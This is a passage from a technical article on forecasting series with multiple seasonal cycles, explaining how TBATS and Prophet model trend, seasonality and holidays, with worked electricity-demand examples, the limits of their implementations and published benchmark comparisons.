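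The trouble with BATS is that it stores a seasonal value for every position in every cycle, and each needs a starting value. Hourly data with a daily and a weekly cycle require $24 + 168 = 192$ seasonal values, and adding a yearly cycle brings the total to 8,958. According to *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles*, even the 168 values of a weekly cycle can make a model noisy and unstable.

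This storage limits BATS in two other ways. First, BATS has to round fractional periods. Second, an observation at 9:00 on Monday corrects only the entries for that time. The entries for 8:55 and 9:05 stay the same, although call volumes or electricity demand at those times are usually very similar.

### TBATS: harmonics that move

TBATS replaces each list of seasonal values with a small number of harmonics. The seasonal term in the first equation becomes $s^{(i)}_{t-1}$, which is the sum of $k_i$ waves, $s^{(i)}_{t-1} = \sum_{j=1}^{k_i} s^{(i)}_{j,t-1}$. Each wave has a companion value $s^{*(i)}_{j,t}$, and the model updates the two together after every observation:

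$$\begin{aligned}
s^{(i)}_{j,t} &= s^{(i)}_{j,t-1}\cos\omega_j + s^{*(i)}_{j,t-1}\sin\omega_j + \gamma^{(i)}_1 d_t\\
s^{*(i)}_{j,t} &= -s^{(i)}_{j,t-1}\sin\omega_j + s^{*(i)}_{j,t-1}\cos\omega_j + \gamma^{(i)}_2 d_t
\end{aligned}
\qquad \omega_j = \frac{2\pi j}{m_i}.$$

The cosines and sines rotate the pair by a fixed angle at each time step. For a daily cycle in hourly data, the first harmonic rotates by 15 degrees an hour and returns to its starting point after 24 hours. The period $m_i$ appears only in the angle, so it can be any number above 2, whole or fractional.

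The last terms change the shape of the cycle. Suppose the daily cycle has five harmonics, $\gamma_1 = 0.01$ and $\gamma_2 = 0$, and demand at six in the evening is 100 megawatts higher than predicted. Each of the five waves rises by 1 megawatt. These increases all peak at the next observation, so the seasonal value for seven o'clock that evening and every later evening rises by 5 megawatts. The value for six o'clock rises by 3.3, and the value for seven in the morning falls by 1. The changes cancel out over the day because lasting changes in average demand belong to the level. A nonzero $\gamma_2$ shifts the correction towards earlier or later hours.

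If both parameters are zero, the waves repeat unchanged and the seasonal pattern is an ordinary Fourier series with fixed coefficients, as in harmonic regression or Prophet. TBATS therefore includes the fixed pattern as a special case and can estimate from the data how far to depart from it. But all the harmonics of a cycle share the same two parameters, so the whole daily curve has to adapt at the same rate even if only the midday hours are changing, for instance because of solar panels.

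A cycle with $k_i$ harmonics needs $2k_i$ starting values, and finding them is easier than it looks. In tsmodels' *The Innovations State Space Model*, the documentation of a newer R implementation, the derivation runs as follows. Collect the level, slope, seasonal waves and ARMA terms in a vector $\mathbf{x}_t$. The model then has the form

$$y_t^{(\lambda)} = \mathbf{w}'\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \mathbf{g}\,\varepsilon_t,$$

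where $\mathbf{F}$ carries the vector forward one step and $\mathbf{g}$ holds the smoothing parameters. Substituting the error from the first equation into the second gives $\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \mathbf{g}\,y_t^{(\lambda)}$, with $\mathbf{D} = \mathbf{F} - \mathbf{g}\mathbf{w}'$. Working back to the start of the series, every error turns out to be a known quantity minus a weighted sum of the starting values:

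$$\varepsilon_t = \tilde{y}_t - \mathbf{w}'\mathbf{D}^{t-1}\mathbf{x}_0.$$

Here $\tilde{y}_t$ is the error the model would make if every starting value were zero. For given smoothing parameters, a single linear regression therefore yields all the starting values. Only the remaining parameters need a numerical search, and for two cycles these are the ARMA coefficients and eight others ($\lambda$, $\phi$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and four $\gamma$'s).

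The formula also shows when a model is usable. If every eigenvalue of $\mathbf{D}$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value, $\mathbf{D}^{t-1}$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so the influence of the starting values dies out. Statisticians call such a model forecastable.

### Choosing the number of harmonics

Trying every combination of harmonics would take far too long. A daily period of 169 allows up to 84 harmonics and a weekly period of 845 allows up to 422, which gives more than 35,000 pairs. De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder instead use a three-stage shortcut.

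They begin with a regression, which is much faster to fit than the full model. After removing the trend from the first few cycles, they regress the data on one harmonic, then two, and so on. An F-test decides whether each addition is worthwhile. If $\text{SSE}_0$ and $\text{SSE}_1$ are the sums of squared errors without and with the new harmonic, $n$ is the number of observations and $c$ the number of coefficients in the larger regression, the test statistic is

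$$F = \frac{(\text{SSE}_0 - \text{SSE}_1)/2}{\text{SSE}_1/(n-c)}.$$

The full model starts with the number of significant harmonics. The procedure then adds harmonics to one cycle at a time, holding the others constant, until the AIC stops falling. Starting values count as parameters, so each extra harmonic must improve the fit enough to offset a 4-point penalty.

Finally, the procedure applies the order search of auto.arima() to the residuals. It then refits the whole model with the selected ARMA orders and keeps them only if the AIC falls.

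The R function tbats() does not follow the published procedure exactly. Its source code, *TBATS model* by srazbash (Slava Razbash, who wrote the function with Hyndman), still contains a function for the F-test but never calls it. The code works through these steps instead:

1. Fit a non-seasonal model as a benchmark.
2. Give every cycle one harmonic, and switch on the transformation and the damped trend where the user and the data allow them.
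3. Take the shortest cycle and fit models with 5, 6 and 7 harmonics. If 6 is best, stop there. If 5 or 7 is best, continue in that direction until the AIC rises. A cycle that allows no more than 6 harmonics starts at its maximum and works down.
4. Repeat this for the next longer cycle, keeping the earlier choices.
5. With the harmonics fixed, compare up to six models: with or without the transformation, and with no trend, a plain trend or a damped trend. Search for ARMA errors in each.
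6. Return the model with the lowest AIC, which can be the non-seasonal one.

This search can stop too soon. If the daily cycle has two identical peaks exactly twelve hours apart, only the even harmonics contribute. Six harmonics then beat five, but seven fit no better than six and carry a penalty 4 points higher, so the function stops at six and never tries the eighth, even if it would improve the fit. The order of the steps also matters. The function chooses the daily shape while the weekly and yearly cycles have a single harmonic each, and it chooses all of the shapes before it considers ARMA errors. Some harmonics may therefore only reflect correlation between neighbouring errors, which ARMA terms would have captured with fewer parameters.

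### A limit on the longer cycle

The R function uses a blunt rule to avoid duplicate harmonics. It limits the longer cycle to the harmonics before the first one that repeats a shorter cycle. In hourly data, the seventh weekly harmonic repeats the daily cycle, so the weekly cycle can have at most six harmonics.

Six harmonics are enough to give each day of the week its own average level. They are not enough to let the daily curve differ between days. A daily wave whose size rises and falls over the week is the product of a daily and a weekly wave, and

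$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 7t}{168}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{168}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 6t}{168}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 8t}{168}\right).$$

It needs the eighth weekly harmonic, which the function never tries. A logarithmic transformation helps with one kind of seasonal interaction, where the daily pattern scales with the day's average. If Sunday demand is 10% lower on average, the Sunday peaks and troughs shrink by 10% as well. But the transformation can't move the morning peak from eight o'clock to ten.

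The rule applies only if the long period is a whole multiple of the short one. A daily series with periods of 7 and 365.25 has no exact duplicates among its weekly and yearly harmonics, so its yearly cycle may have up to 182 harmonics.

### The user supplies the periods

Neither version of the procedure detects seasonal periods. The R function takes them from the data, if the user has declared them there, or from the *seasonal.periods* argument. If the periods are in neither place, it fits a non-seasonal model. The manual page *TBATS*, which describes an interface to the function for a newer family of R packages, explicitly states that the user must supply them.

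The function checks the declared cycles only as a group, by comparing seasonal models with a non-seasonal benchmark that it can select instead. Every seasonal model keeps at least one harmonic for each declared cycle, even if that cycle is absent from the data. If a user forgets to declare the weekly cycle of an hourly series, the function leaves it out of the model without warning.

### Weekly gasoline in the United States

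De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder tested TBATS on three series, each with a different difficulty. The simplest is the weekly supply of gasoline in the United States, which has one cycle with a fractional period of 52.18 weeks. They fitted the models to the first 484 of its 745 observations, a little over nine years, and tested them on the last 261, or five years.

The procedure selected seven harmonics, so TBATS describes the yearly pattern with 14 starting values, while BATS needs 52. BATS also rounds the year to 52 weeks. Over the whole series, this error adds up to about two and a half weeks, and the model can correct it only by constantly updating its seasonal pattern. TBATS forecast the withheld weeks more accurately.

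With seven harmonics, the shortest wave lasts about seven and a half weeks, so the seasonal pattern can follow the summer rise in driving but not a jump in the single week of a public holiday. Adding more harmonics would not have improved the fit enough to offset the AIC's penalty for extra parameters. This is reasonable with only nine years of data, since each week of the year had occurred just nine times.

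### Calls to a bank, every five minutes

The second series is the bank call data that OTexts also models. It has periods of 169 and 845 and covers twelve weeks in the spring of 2003, or 10,140 observations.

The procedure chose 29 harmonics for the day and 15 for the week. BATS and TBATS then need very different numbers of seasonal starting values:

| | BATS | TBATS |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cycle, period 169 | 169 | 58 |
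| Weekly cycle, period 845 | 845 | 30 |
| Total | 1,014 | 88 |
| Total without duplicates | 844 | 82 |

The last row allows for overlap between the daily and weekly cycles. In BATS, the weekly list already contains a full curve for every day, so the daily list adds nothing to the starting pattern. In TBATS, the 5th, 10th and 15th weekly harmonics are the same waves as the first three daily ones. Even so, BATS has about ten times as many values to estimate. If both models used all 10,140 observations, the squared errors of BATS would have to be about 14% smaller than those of TBATS for the two to have the same AIC. TBATS also forecast the withheld data better.

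It is less clear whether the calls need that much detail. The 29th daily harmonic completes a wave every 29 minutes, and the OTexts model has only 10 and 5 harmonics for the two cycles. The published model has 54 more distinct seasonal coefficients than the OTexts model, but even if all of them were useless and fixed over time, estimating them would raise the expected squared error by only about half a percent in a series this long. In a series of 500 observations, estimating them would raise it by more than 10%.

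Today's R function also cannot produce the published model. Its rule against duplicates limits the weekly cycle to four harmonics, because the fifth repeats the daily cycle. The function therefore drops the three duplicates among the published model's 15 weekly harmonics and the eight others above the fourth, which are the ones that let the daily curve vary over the week.

### Electricity in Turkey: two calendars

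The third series is daily electricity demand in Turkey from 2000 to 2008. It has a weekly cycle and two yearly ones, the Gregorian year of 365.25 days and the Islamic year of 354.37 days. The feast at the end of Ramadan fell on 27 December in 2000 and on 30 September in 2008.

A model with only the Gregorian year predicts the drop in demand for such a holiday on last year's date, about eleven days too late. Letting the seasonal pattern change over time does not help, because the model then fits last year's date more closely. Adding a third period of 354.37 days gives the model a cycle in which the holiday always falls at the same point. BATS would have to round the yearly periods to 354 and 365 days, so its yearly patterns would slowly drift out of step with both calendars.

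Separating two such similar cycles takes a lot of data. The first harmonics of the two years start in step and need

$$\frac{1}{1/354.37 - 1/365.25} \approx 11{,}900 \text{ days},$$

or almost 33 years, to drift apart and come back together. In nine years they complete little more than a quarter of this, so a slow yearly wave could belong to either calendar. Higher harmonics separate faster. The tenth ones drift apart and back in about three and a quarter years, and the series contains nearly three such rounds. This suits the problem fairly well, since the weather produces a smooth pattern and the holidays a sharp one.

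However, sharp patterns need many harmonics. The month of Ramadan spans half a wave of the sixth harmonic of the Islamic year, but a three-day feast spans half a wave of about the 59th, and including every harmonic up to that one would take 118 starting values. An analyst could instead describe the feast with one variable that is 1 on those three days and 0 otherwise. This variable would also follow the announced dates exactly, whereas a fixed cycle of 354.37 days can miss the true date by a day because Islamic months last 29 or 30 days.

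De Livera and Hyndman describe the forecasts in their three studies as excellent over a range of horizons. The comparisons with BATS support the narrower conclusion that harmonics are better than stored values when periods are long or fractional. They do not show how TBATS would compare with a model that an analyst built for Turkish demand, using inputs such as holidays and temperatures.

### Slow fitting

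TBATS is slow on long series. If tbats() had to find the 29 daily harmonics of the bank's calls, it would fit one initial model, then models with 5, 6 and 7 harmonics, and then one for each number from 8 to 30. That is 27 fits, and each passes through the whole series many times. The weekly cycle, the trend and the ARMA errors would add about a dozen more.

Users often shorten the data to save time. An earlier edition of the OTexts textbook fits TBATS to only the last 1,000 or so of the bank's observations, which cover about six working days. The model still includes a weekly period of 845 observations, but with barely more than one week of data, it can't distinguish a regular Monday effect from one busy Monday. An analyst who has to cut a series this short would do better to drop the weekly period, or to keep all the weeks and add the calls up into half-hourly totals.

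Missing values can also shorten the series, because srazbash's code uses only the longest unbroken stretch. If one hour is missing in the middle of two years of demand data, the code discards half the series, and the rest may be too short to model a yearly cycle.

### No outside variables

TBATS forecasts a series only from its own past. The R function accepts temperatures or holidays as an extra argument but ignores them without warning, as Hyndman notes in *TBATS with regressors* on his blog, Hyndsight.

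The obstacle is theoretical. Hyndman included outside variables in exponential smoothing models in a book and an article, both from 2008. Ahmad Farid Osman, a doctoral student at Monash University, then found that these models are never forecastable, so the influence of the starting values never dies out. Osman and King proposed a formulation that avoids this problem. In Research tips' *Exponential smoothing and regressors*, Hyndman calls their version much messier and probably harder to interpret, and says that the *forecast* package may never include such models.

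Hyndman's choice in these cases is auto.arima() with Fourier terms and the outside variables. Unlike TBATS, this model can use tomorrow's temperature forecast and a list of holidays, but its seasonal pattern is fixed. That is often a good trade-off for electricity demand, where a heatwave can matter more than a gradual change in the daily curve.

### Wide prediction intervals

TBATS prediction intervals are often too wide. A likely reason is the way errors accumulate in the model. On the transformed scale, the variance of the forecast $h$ steps ahead is

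$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\left[1 + \sum_{j=1}^{h-1} c_j^2\right], \qquad c_j = \mathbf{w}'\mathbf{F}^{j-1}\mathbf{g},$$

where $c_j$ is the effect of one of today's errors on the forecast $j$ steps later. Take hourly data with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no slope. Leaving the seasonal terms aside, $c_j$ is always 0.1, and the interval a week ahead is 1.6 times as wide as the interval for the next hour. With an undamped slope and $\beta = 0.001$, $c_j$ becomes $0.1 + 0.001j$ and the interval is 2.7 times as wide. A very small smoothing parameter can thus dominate the result. Actual demand seldom wanders off in this way; after a cold week it returns to about its usual level.

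### Newer implementations

The R function tbats() has changed mostly in its details. According to the change log, *forecast 9.0.2*, version 4.05 allowed zeros and negative values, which the function handles by switching off the transformation. Version 6.0 dealt with occasional instability in estimation, and version 8.17 added a way to simulate future paths from a fitted model.

The R package *tsissm* rebuilds the model more thoroughly. CRAN's *Linear Innovations State Space Unobserved Components Model* (2026) lists version 1.0.3, dated July 2026. The package accepts missing values, so a gap no longer means losing half the series. It also accepts external variables, whose coefficients are constants outside the vector $\mathbf{x}_t$, so the condition on $\mathbf{D}$ doesn't involve them. For the intervals, it offers error distributions with heavier tails than the normal, and a variance that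 changes over time, which suits series with both calm and volatile periods.

The two packages also estimate the model differently. According to tsmodels, the *forecast* package assigns an infinitely bad score to any parameter values that violate forecastability. A numerical search can get stuck at the edge of the region where those values lie. The newer package instead passes the constraint and its derivatives to the optimiser. It also recalculates the starting values whenever it tries a new $\lambda$, whereas *forecast* converts the old ones to the new scale.

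*tsissm* can fit every combination of harmonics, trend and ARMA orders that the user allows. This removes the risk of stopping the search too soon, but it can mean fitting many models. For hourly data, allowing up to 11 daily and 6 weekly harmonics gives 66 combinations, before counting the options for trend and ARMA orders. The user can keep the best model by AIC or BIC (which penalizes extra parameters more heavily in long series), or average the forecasts of the best few. Averaging makes sense when several models score almost the same, because choosing one of them would be nearly arbitrary.

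Python users have two main options. The *tbats* package on PyPI, now at version 1.2.0, is designed to match the R function as closely as possible. The other option is AutoTBATS, a model in the StatsForecast library that is also available through Darts, a collection of forecasting models with a common interface. AutoTBATS uses the AIC to decide on the transformation, trend, damping and ARMA errors.

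Darts handles outside variables by first regressing the series on them and then fitting TBATS to the residuals. This avoids Osman's problem but can create another. Temperature has its own daily and yearly cycles, so if the regression has no seasonal terms, the estimated effect of temperature includes part of the ordinary rise in demand between night and afternoon. The forecast will then be too high on an unusually warm night.

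## Prophet: fitting a curve with calendar cycles

Prophet forecasts a series from the calendar. It fits a curve to the past values, with the date as its basic input, and extends the curve into the future. Sean Taylor and Benjamin Letham developed it at Facebook, which released it as open-source software in February 2017. Taylor and Letham, in *Prophet Forecasting at Scale*, list uses such as estimating how many servers, meals or parking spaces a company will need. Their model has four terms:

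$$y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $g(t)$ is the trend, $s(t)$ the sum of the seasonal cycles, $h(t)$ the effect of holidays and $\varepsilon_t$ a normally distributed error. ARIMA, exponential smoothing and TBATS forecast forward from the latest observations. In *Forecasting at Scale*, Taylor and Letham (2017) instead describe Prophet as "a curve-fitting exercise" and accept that it ignores the dependence between neighbouring observations.

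In return, the model is easy to fit and to extend. Each observation is one row of a regression, so a missing hour means one row fewer, whereas tbats() discards all the data on one side of the gap. The observations don't have to be evenly spaced. Users can also add outside variables such as temperature, if they can supply the future values.

### A trend made of straight pieces

The default trend is a line whose slope can change at certain dates, called changepoints. With $S$ changepoints at times $s_1, \dots, s_S$, it is

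$$g(t) = m + kt + \sum_{j:\, s_j \le t} \delta_j\,(t - s_j),$$

where $m$ is the starting level, $k$ the starting slope and $\delta_j$ the change in slope at $s_j$. If demand grows by 10 megawatts a day and a changepoint has $\delta_j = 5$, demand grows by 15 megawatts a day from then on. The pieces always join up, so the trend can bend but not jump.

Users can specify the changepoints, for example the dates of product launches. Otherwise Prophet places 25 candidates at even intervals in the first 80% of the history. In three years of daily data they are about 35 days apart, and the last one comes 219 days before the end. The slope can't change after that date, and the forecast extends it in a straight line. *Trend changepoints*, a page of Facebook's official documentation, explains that the 80% limit leaves plenty of data for estimating the final slope and avoids fitting fluctuations at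 the end of the series. The limit also makes Prophet slow to respond to real changes. If growth stopped 100 days ago, the final slope is a compromise between the 119 days of growth after the last changepoint and the 100 days without growth.

Most series don't change direction 25 times, so Prophet has to ignore most of the candidates. It does this by giving each $\delta_j$ a Laplace prior, a probability distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a scale $\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ holds the changes closer to zero, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the trend becomes a single straight line.

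Prophet can also fit a logistic trend instead of a linear one, so that growth levels off at a ceiling. Taylor and Letham wanted this for series such as the number of Facebook users in a region, which can't exceed the number of people with internet access. The user has to supply the ceiling, which may change over time. A third option, added in 2020, is a flat trend.

### Cycles and holidays

The seasonal part is a sum of Fourier series, one for each cycle. Prophet measures periods in days, so the yearly period is 365.25 and the weekly period is 7 whether the data are hourly or daily. Each Fourier coefficient has a normal prior centred on zero.

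Holidays need separate treatment because they are short and some, such as Thanksgiving in the United States, change date from year to year. Prophet gives each holiday an indicator variable that is 1 on its dates and 0 otherwise, and a coefficient $\kappa_i$ for the size of its effect. The user can include the days around a holiday, each of which gets its own coefficient. The model includes no holidays by default, but the user can supply a list or choose a country. The R version has a table of national holidays from 1995 to 2045, according to the package manual, *Automatic Forecasting Procedure* (Duong, Taylor and Letham, 2026).

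For Turkish electricity demand, such a list could replace the third seasonal period in TBATS. But Prophet adds the holiday and weekday effects together, so Christmas lowers predicted demand by the same amount on a Sunday as on a Wednesday, although Sunday demand is already low. Each holiday indicator also covers a whole calendar day. If a holiday lowers hourly demand by 3,000 megawatts at 9 a.m. and by 200 at 3 a.m., Prophet subtracts about the day's average reduction from both hours.

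### How the fit works

Prophet estimates all the coefficients together by maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which finds the most probable values given the data and the priors. Taking logarithms turns this into a penalised regression. Leaving out constants and the weak priors on the starting level, starting slope and noise, Prophet minimises

$$n\log\sigma_\varepsilon + \frac{1}{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\sum_{t}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2 + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\beta_i^2 + \frac{1}{2\nu^2}\sum_i\kappa_i^2,$$

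where $\hat y_t$ is the fitted curve without the error, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the size of the noise, $\beta_i$ the Fourier coefficients, and $\sigma$ and $\nu$ the prior scales for seasons and holidays. The first two terms measure the fit and the other three are penalties.

The penalty on $|\delta_j|$ can remove a changepoint completely. With the default $\tau = 0.05$, it rises by 20 points for every unit of $|\delta_j|$. If a small bend at some date would improve the fit by less than 20 points per unit, the best value of $\delta_j$ is exactly zero. The squared penalties on the other coefficients are almost flat near zero, so they shrink those coefficients without removing any.

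Converting to the original units shows how strong the penalties are. Before fitting, Prophet divides the series by its largest absolute value and measures time as a fraction of the history. For three years of demand with a peak of 12,000 megawatts, $\delta_j = 0.05$ is a change in growth of 200 megawatts a year. The penalty for this change is one point of log-likelihood, the same as the AIC penalty for one parameter.

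The seasonal penalty is negligible by comparison. Its default scale is $\sigma = 10$, ten times the largest value in the series. A wave of 1,200 megawatts has a scaled coefficient of 0.1 and adds a penalty of 0.00005 points. By default, the number of harmonics is in practice the only limit on seasonal detail. Holiday coefficients have the same scale, so if the history contains only one Thanksgiving, its coefficient absorbs nearly everything unusual about that day.

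These penalties don't grow with the number of observations, but the sum of squared errors does. Hourly data have 24 times as many observations as daily averages over the same three years, so $\tau = 0.05$ restrains the trend much less.

### Simulating future trend changes

Prophet's forecast extends the final slope, but its prediction intervals assume that the slope will keep changing as it did in the past. Nextjournal's *Facebook Prophet*, a copy of part of the documentation, calls future trend changes the biggest source of uncertainty.

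Facebook's source code for the package, *R/prophet.R*, simulates 1,000 futures. In each, it draws a random number of new changepoints, at the same average rate as the candidates in the history, and places them randomly across the forecast period. It draws the size of each change from a Laplace distribution whose scale $\lambda$ is the average of the past $|\delta_j|$. It adds random noise and reports the range of the middle 80% of the simulated values.

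The uncertainty of the trend grows quickly with the horizon. If $H$ is the horizon as a fraction of the history, the standard deviation of the simulated trend is

$$\lambda\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\,S H^3}.$$

Suppose the three years of demand contain three slope changes of 0.1, and the slope does not change at the other 22 candidates. Then $\lambda = 0.3/25 = 0.012$, and the standard deviation is about 113 megawatts one year ahead and 320 megawatts two years ahead.

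Averaging over all the candidates makes these figures too small. Over a future as long as the history, the simulation produces about 25 small changes instead of three large ones, so its spread is only about half of what three changes of 0.1 would cause. Taylor and Letham don't expect the intervals to have exact coverage, but recommend them partly as a warning of overfitting, since a more flexible trend produces larger past changes and therefore wider intervals.

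By default, the intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the seasonal coefficients. To include it, the user must switch from MAP estimation to full Bayesian sampling, which is slower.

### What the data decide and what the defaults decide

The division between estimated and preset parts is clear from the code:

| Part | Estimated from the series | Preset by default |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | level, starting slope, 25 slope changes | straight pieces, candidate dates, $\tau = 0.05$ |
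| Yearly cycle | 20 coefficients | period 365.25 days, 10 harmonics, $\sigma = 10$ |
| Weekly cycle | 6 coefficients | period 7 days, 3 harmonics, $\sigma = 10$ |
| Daily cycle | 8 coefficients | period 1 day, 4 harmonics, $\sigma = 10$ |
| Holidays | one coefficient per listed day | no holidays; $\nu = 10$ if the user adds them |

Taylor and Letham found that 10 yearly and 3 weekly harmonics work well for most problems. They mention that a criterion such as the AIC could choose these numbers instead, but Prophet doesn't do this automatically.

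Prophet's defaults suit daily business data best. Three weekly harmonics can reproduce any pattern over the seven days of the week, and ten yearly ones can follow a dip about 18 days wide. The defaults are less well suited to hourly data. With daily, weekly and yearly cycles, Prophet uses 34 seasonal coefficients, nearly as many as the 36 in the OTexts model of electricity demand in Victoria. But Prophet has 4 harmonics for the day and 10 for the year, compared with 10 and 3 in the OTexts model.

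The weekly cycle also becomes too smooth in hourly data. Suppose demand is 1,000 megawatts lower throughout the weekend than on weekdays. The best-fitting curve with three weekly harmonics is already more than 200 megawatts below the weekday level at 6 p.m. on Friday, but only about 700 megawatts below it at 6 a.m. on Saturday.

Monthly data have the opposite problem, because Prophet fits 20 coefficients to a yearly pattern that 11 can describe completely. The fitted curve passes close to the monthly values, but its shape between them is largely arbitrary.

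Prophet switches each cycle on or off by looking at the dates. Prophet's *set_auto_seasonalities* (2026), a help page for the R package, gives the rules, and the source code gives the exact limits:

- The yearly cycle needs at least 730 days between the first and last observations.
- The weekly cycle needs at least 14 days, and a spacing of less than 7 days.
- The daily cycle needs at least 2 days, and a spacing of less than 1 day.

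"Spacing" means the smallest gap in the series. If a daily series recorded at midnight contains one stray observation at noon, Prophet switches on a daily cycle with eight coefficients that the data can't determine.

None of the rules uses the values of the series. Prophet fits a weekly cycle to an hourly temperature series, which does little harm because the coefficients will be close to zero. The yearly rule can do much more harm. Suppose a region with a winter peak has 700 days of hourly demand data, ending in early February. The yearly cycle stays off, so the trend bends to follow the seasons. Demand rises by 2,000 megawatts over the last 140 days, where the trend has no changepoints. Prophet extends that slope, so its forecast rises by another 2,600 megawatts by early August, when demand should have fallen.

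By default, Prophet sets all five of the forecaster's choices by rule: the periods follow from the dates, the level of detail is preset, the seasonal shapes can't change, the cycles don't interact, and the trend continues in a straight line. It estimates only the sizes of the effects from the data. The user can override every rule and add cycles of any period.

### The Facebook events test

*Forecasting at Scale* tests Prophet on one series, the number of events that Facebook users created each day. The series has a weekly and a yearly cycle, a sharp dip around Christmas and New Year, some outliers and a change of trend in its last six months. Taylor and Letham compare Prophet with auto.arima(), ets(), a seasonal naive forecast with a weekly period, and TBATS with weekly and yearly periods.

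The forecasts started from nine dates, one per quarter starting after the first year, and ran up to 180 days ahead. After the percentage errors (MAPE) were smoothed across horizons, Prophet with default settings had the lowest error at every horizon.

Plots of forecasts from three of the dates suggest why. The auto.arima() forecasts contained no seasonality and had large errors when the trend changed near the forecast date. Exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast reproduced the weekly cycle but not the yearly one. All four competing methods carried part of the end-of-year dip forward as if it were a lasting change.

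Prophet's forecasts had errors too. The first slightly overfitted the yearly cycle, which Prophet had to estimate from a single year of data. The third missed the recent change in trend, which the fitted trend showed only after Taylor and Letham added three more months of data.

The comparison favored Prophet, because three of its four competitors had no yearly cycle and the series has a large dip each Christmas. Taylor and Letham concede in a footnote that ARIMA models can include seasonal covariates, such as Fourier terms, but they left these out because fitting takes extremely long and many novices lack the expertise. That is a fair point about convenience, but it means the test didn't include auto.arima() with yearly Fourier terms, Prophet's closest statistical rival. TBATS was the only competitor with both weekly and yearly cycles, so its higher error is more informative than the others'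 results.

The nine forecast dates also provide less evidence than they seem to, because they all come from the same series and most test days appear in two forecasts, the dates being three months apart and the horizons six months long. Taylor and Letham had developed the model over many rounds of forecasting at Facebook, so the default settings were likely to suit this kind of data. Results from one series can show that the defaults sometimes work very well, but not how often. Later comparisons on electricity demand and on large collections of series are much less favourable to Prophet.

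The software has also changed since the test. With its current defaults, Prophet would leave out the yearly cycle for about the first four of the nine dates, because the history was shorter than two years, so rerunning the test would not reproduce the published forecasts. The auto.arima() function now uses a newer rule to choose seasonal differences, so its forecasts might include the weekly cycle today.

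### Seasonal shapes that never change

Critics object that Prophet fits one seasonal shape to the whole history, weighting the oldest year as much as the latest. Suppose solar panels reduce midday demand, relative to the rest of the day, by another 100 megawatts every year for six years. The fitted daily curve averages the six years, so it matches the daily pattern from three years before the end. At midday it is about 300 megawatts too high when the forecast begins and 400 too high a year later, whereas TBATS could follow the change.

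A fixed seasonal shape is less of a problem if, as OTexts notes, seasonal patterns are usually stable. It also prevents one strange week from distorting the pattern much. If the shape has changed, the user can drop the older data. Using only the last two years cuts the midday error at the start of the forecast from 300 to about 100 megawatts, but leaves Prophet just two examples of the yearly cycle to estimate it from. If the seasonal swings only grow with the level of the series, taking logarithms or using Prophet's multiplicative mode can handle them.

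### No correction for recent errors

The other main criticism is that no term in the model uses recent errors. If demand has been 500 megawatts above the curve all morning because of a cold spell, Prophet's forecast for the next hour still falls on the curve. Suppose 90% of such a gap remains, on average, after one hour. A model with an autoregressive term would add 450 megawatts to the next forecast, and its typical error one hour ahead would be 56% smaller than Prophet's.

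The advantage fades quickly. After 24 hours, only about 40 of the 500 megawatts remain, and the typical error is less than 1% smaller. The best defence of Prophet's design is that Taylor and Letham usually forecast 30, 90, 180 or 365 days ahead at Facebook, when this morning's error contains almost no information. That defence doesn't apply to a grid operator who needs forecasts for the next few hours.

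Correlated errors can also distort the fit. Prophet treats errors as independent, so a cold month of hourly data counts as more than 700 separate pieces of evidence that demand has risen. The trend may bend upward even though demand will soon return to normal.

Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues (2021) tested the criticism in *NeuralProphet*. NeuralProphet keeps Prophet's trend, Fourier terms and holidays, and can add an autoregressive part. This part uses the last $p$ observations, or lags, to calculate a correction for each of the next $h$ steps. In its basic form it is an ordinary linear regression, but the user can add hidden layers to turn it into a neural network. The seasonal shapes remain fixed, so NeuralProphet doesn't address the earlier criticism directly.

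Triebe and colleagues used 16 series, including electricity demand, solar and wind power, air quality, river flow, births and retail sales. Most had hourly or daily observations. They trained each model on the first 70% of a series and tested it on the next 10%, then moved forward by 5% at a time until they reached the end. They scored the forecasts by MASE, scaled by the average change from one observation to the next. Without lags, the average score was 8.54 for Prophet and 8.49 for NeuralProphet. With lags, NeuralProphet had these scores:

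| Lags | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 15 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | – | – | – |
| 12 | 0.69 | 1.16 | – | – |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 2.07 | – |
| 120 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.97 | 3.77 |

The improvement comes from using recent observations. Even a single lag reduces the score from 8.49 to 0.83, and the near tie without lags rules out the new fitting method as the explanation.

However, the scores are for different horizons. Prophet forecast each test period all at once, whereas the models with lags received every new observation before making their next forecasts. For the hourly demand series from Texas, a test period lasts about 645 days, so Prophet had to forecast almost two years ahead, while NeuralProphet with one lag forecast only one hour ahead. The headline claim that NeuralProphet reduces errors by 55% to 92% therefore combines the benefits of lags and fresh data.

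The comparison still has value. Prophet's forecast for a given hour stays the same until someone refits the model, so a shorter horizon alone wouldn't have helped it. Refitting every night would update the trend but wouldn't correct for a passing cold spell. The 60-step result is the most useful because it shows that lags can help well beyond the next observation. But 60 steps are an hour in the minute-by-minute series, two and a half days in the hourly ones and two months in the daily ones, so even this average mixes very different tasks.

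The results on series of human activity, such as daily births and page views, support the defence of Prophet at long horizons. At 60 steps, Prophet scored 1.11 on these series, and the model with 120 lags did worse, at 1.38. Only the version with a neural network was slightly better than Prophet, at 1.05. Triebe and colleagues attribute Prophet's result to strong seasonality and the short-lived effect of recent conditions. On the energy series, Prophet did much worse than the model with 120 lags at 60 steps, scoring 11.13 against 3.78.

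The NeuralProphet benchmark shows that Prophet loses a lot of short-term accuracy by ignoring recent observations. It doesn't show that NeuralProphet is better than auto.arima(), ets() or TBATS, which have always used recent observations, because it didn't include them.

### The case for an adjustable model

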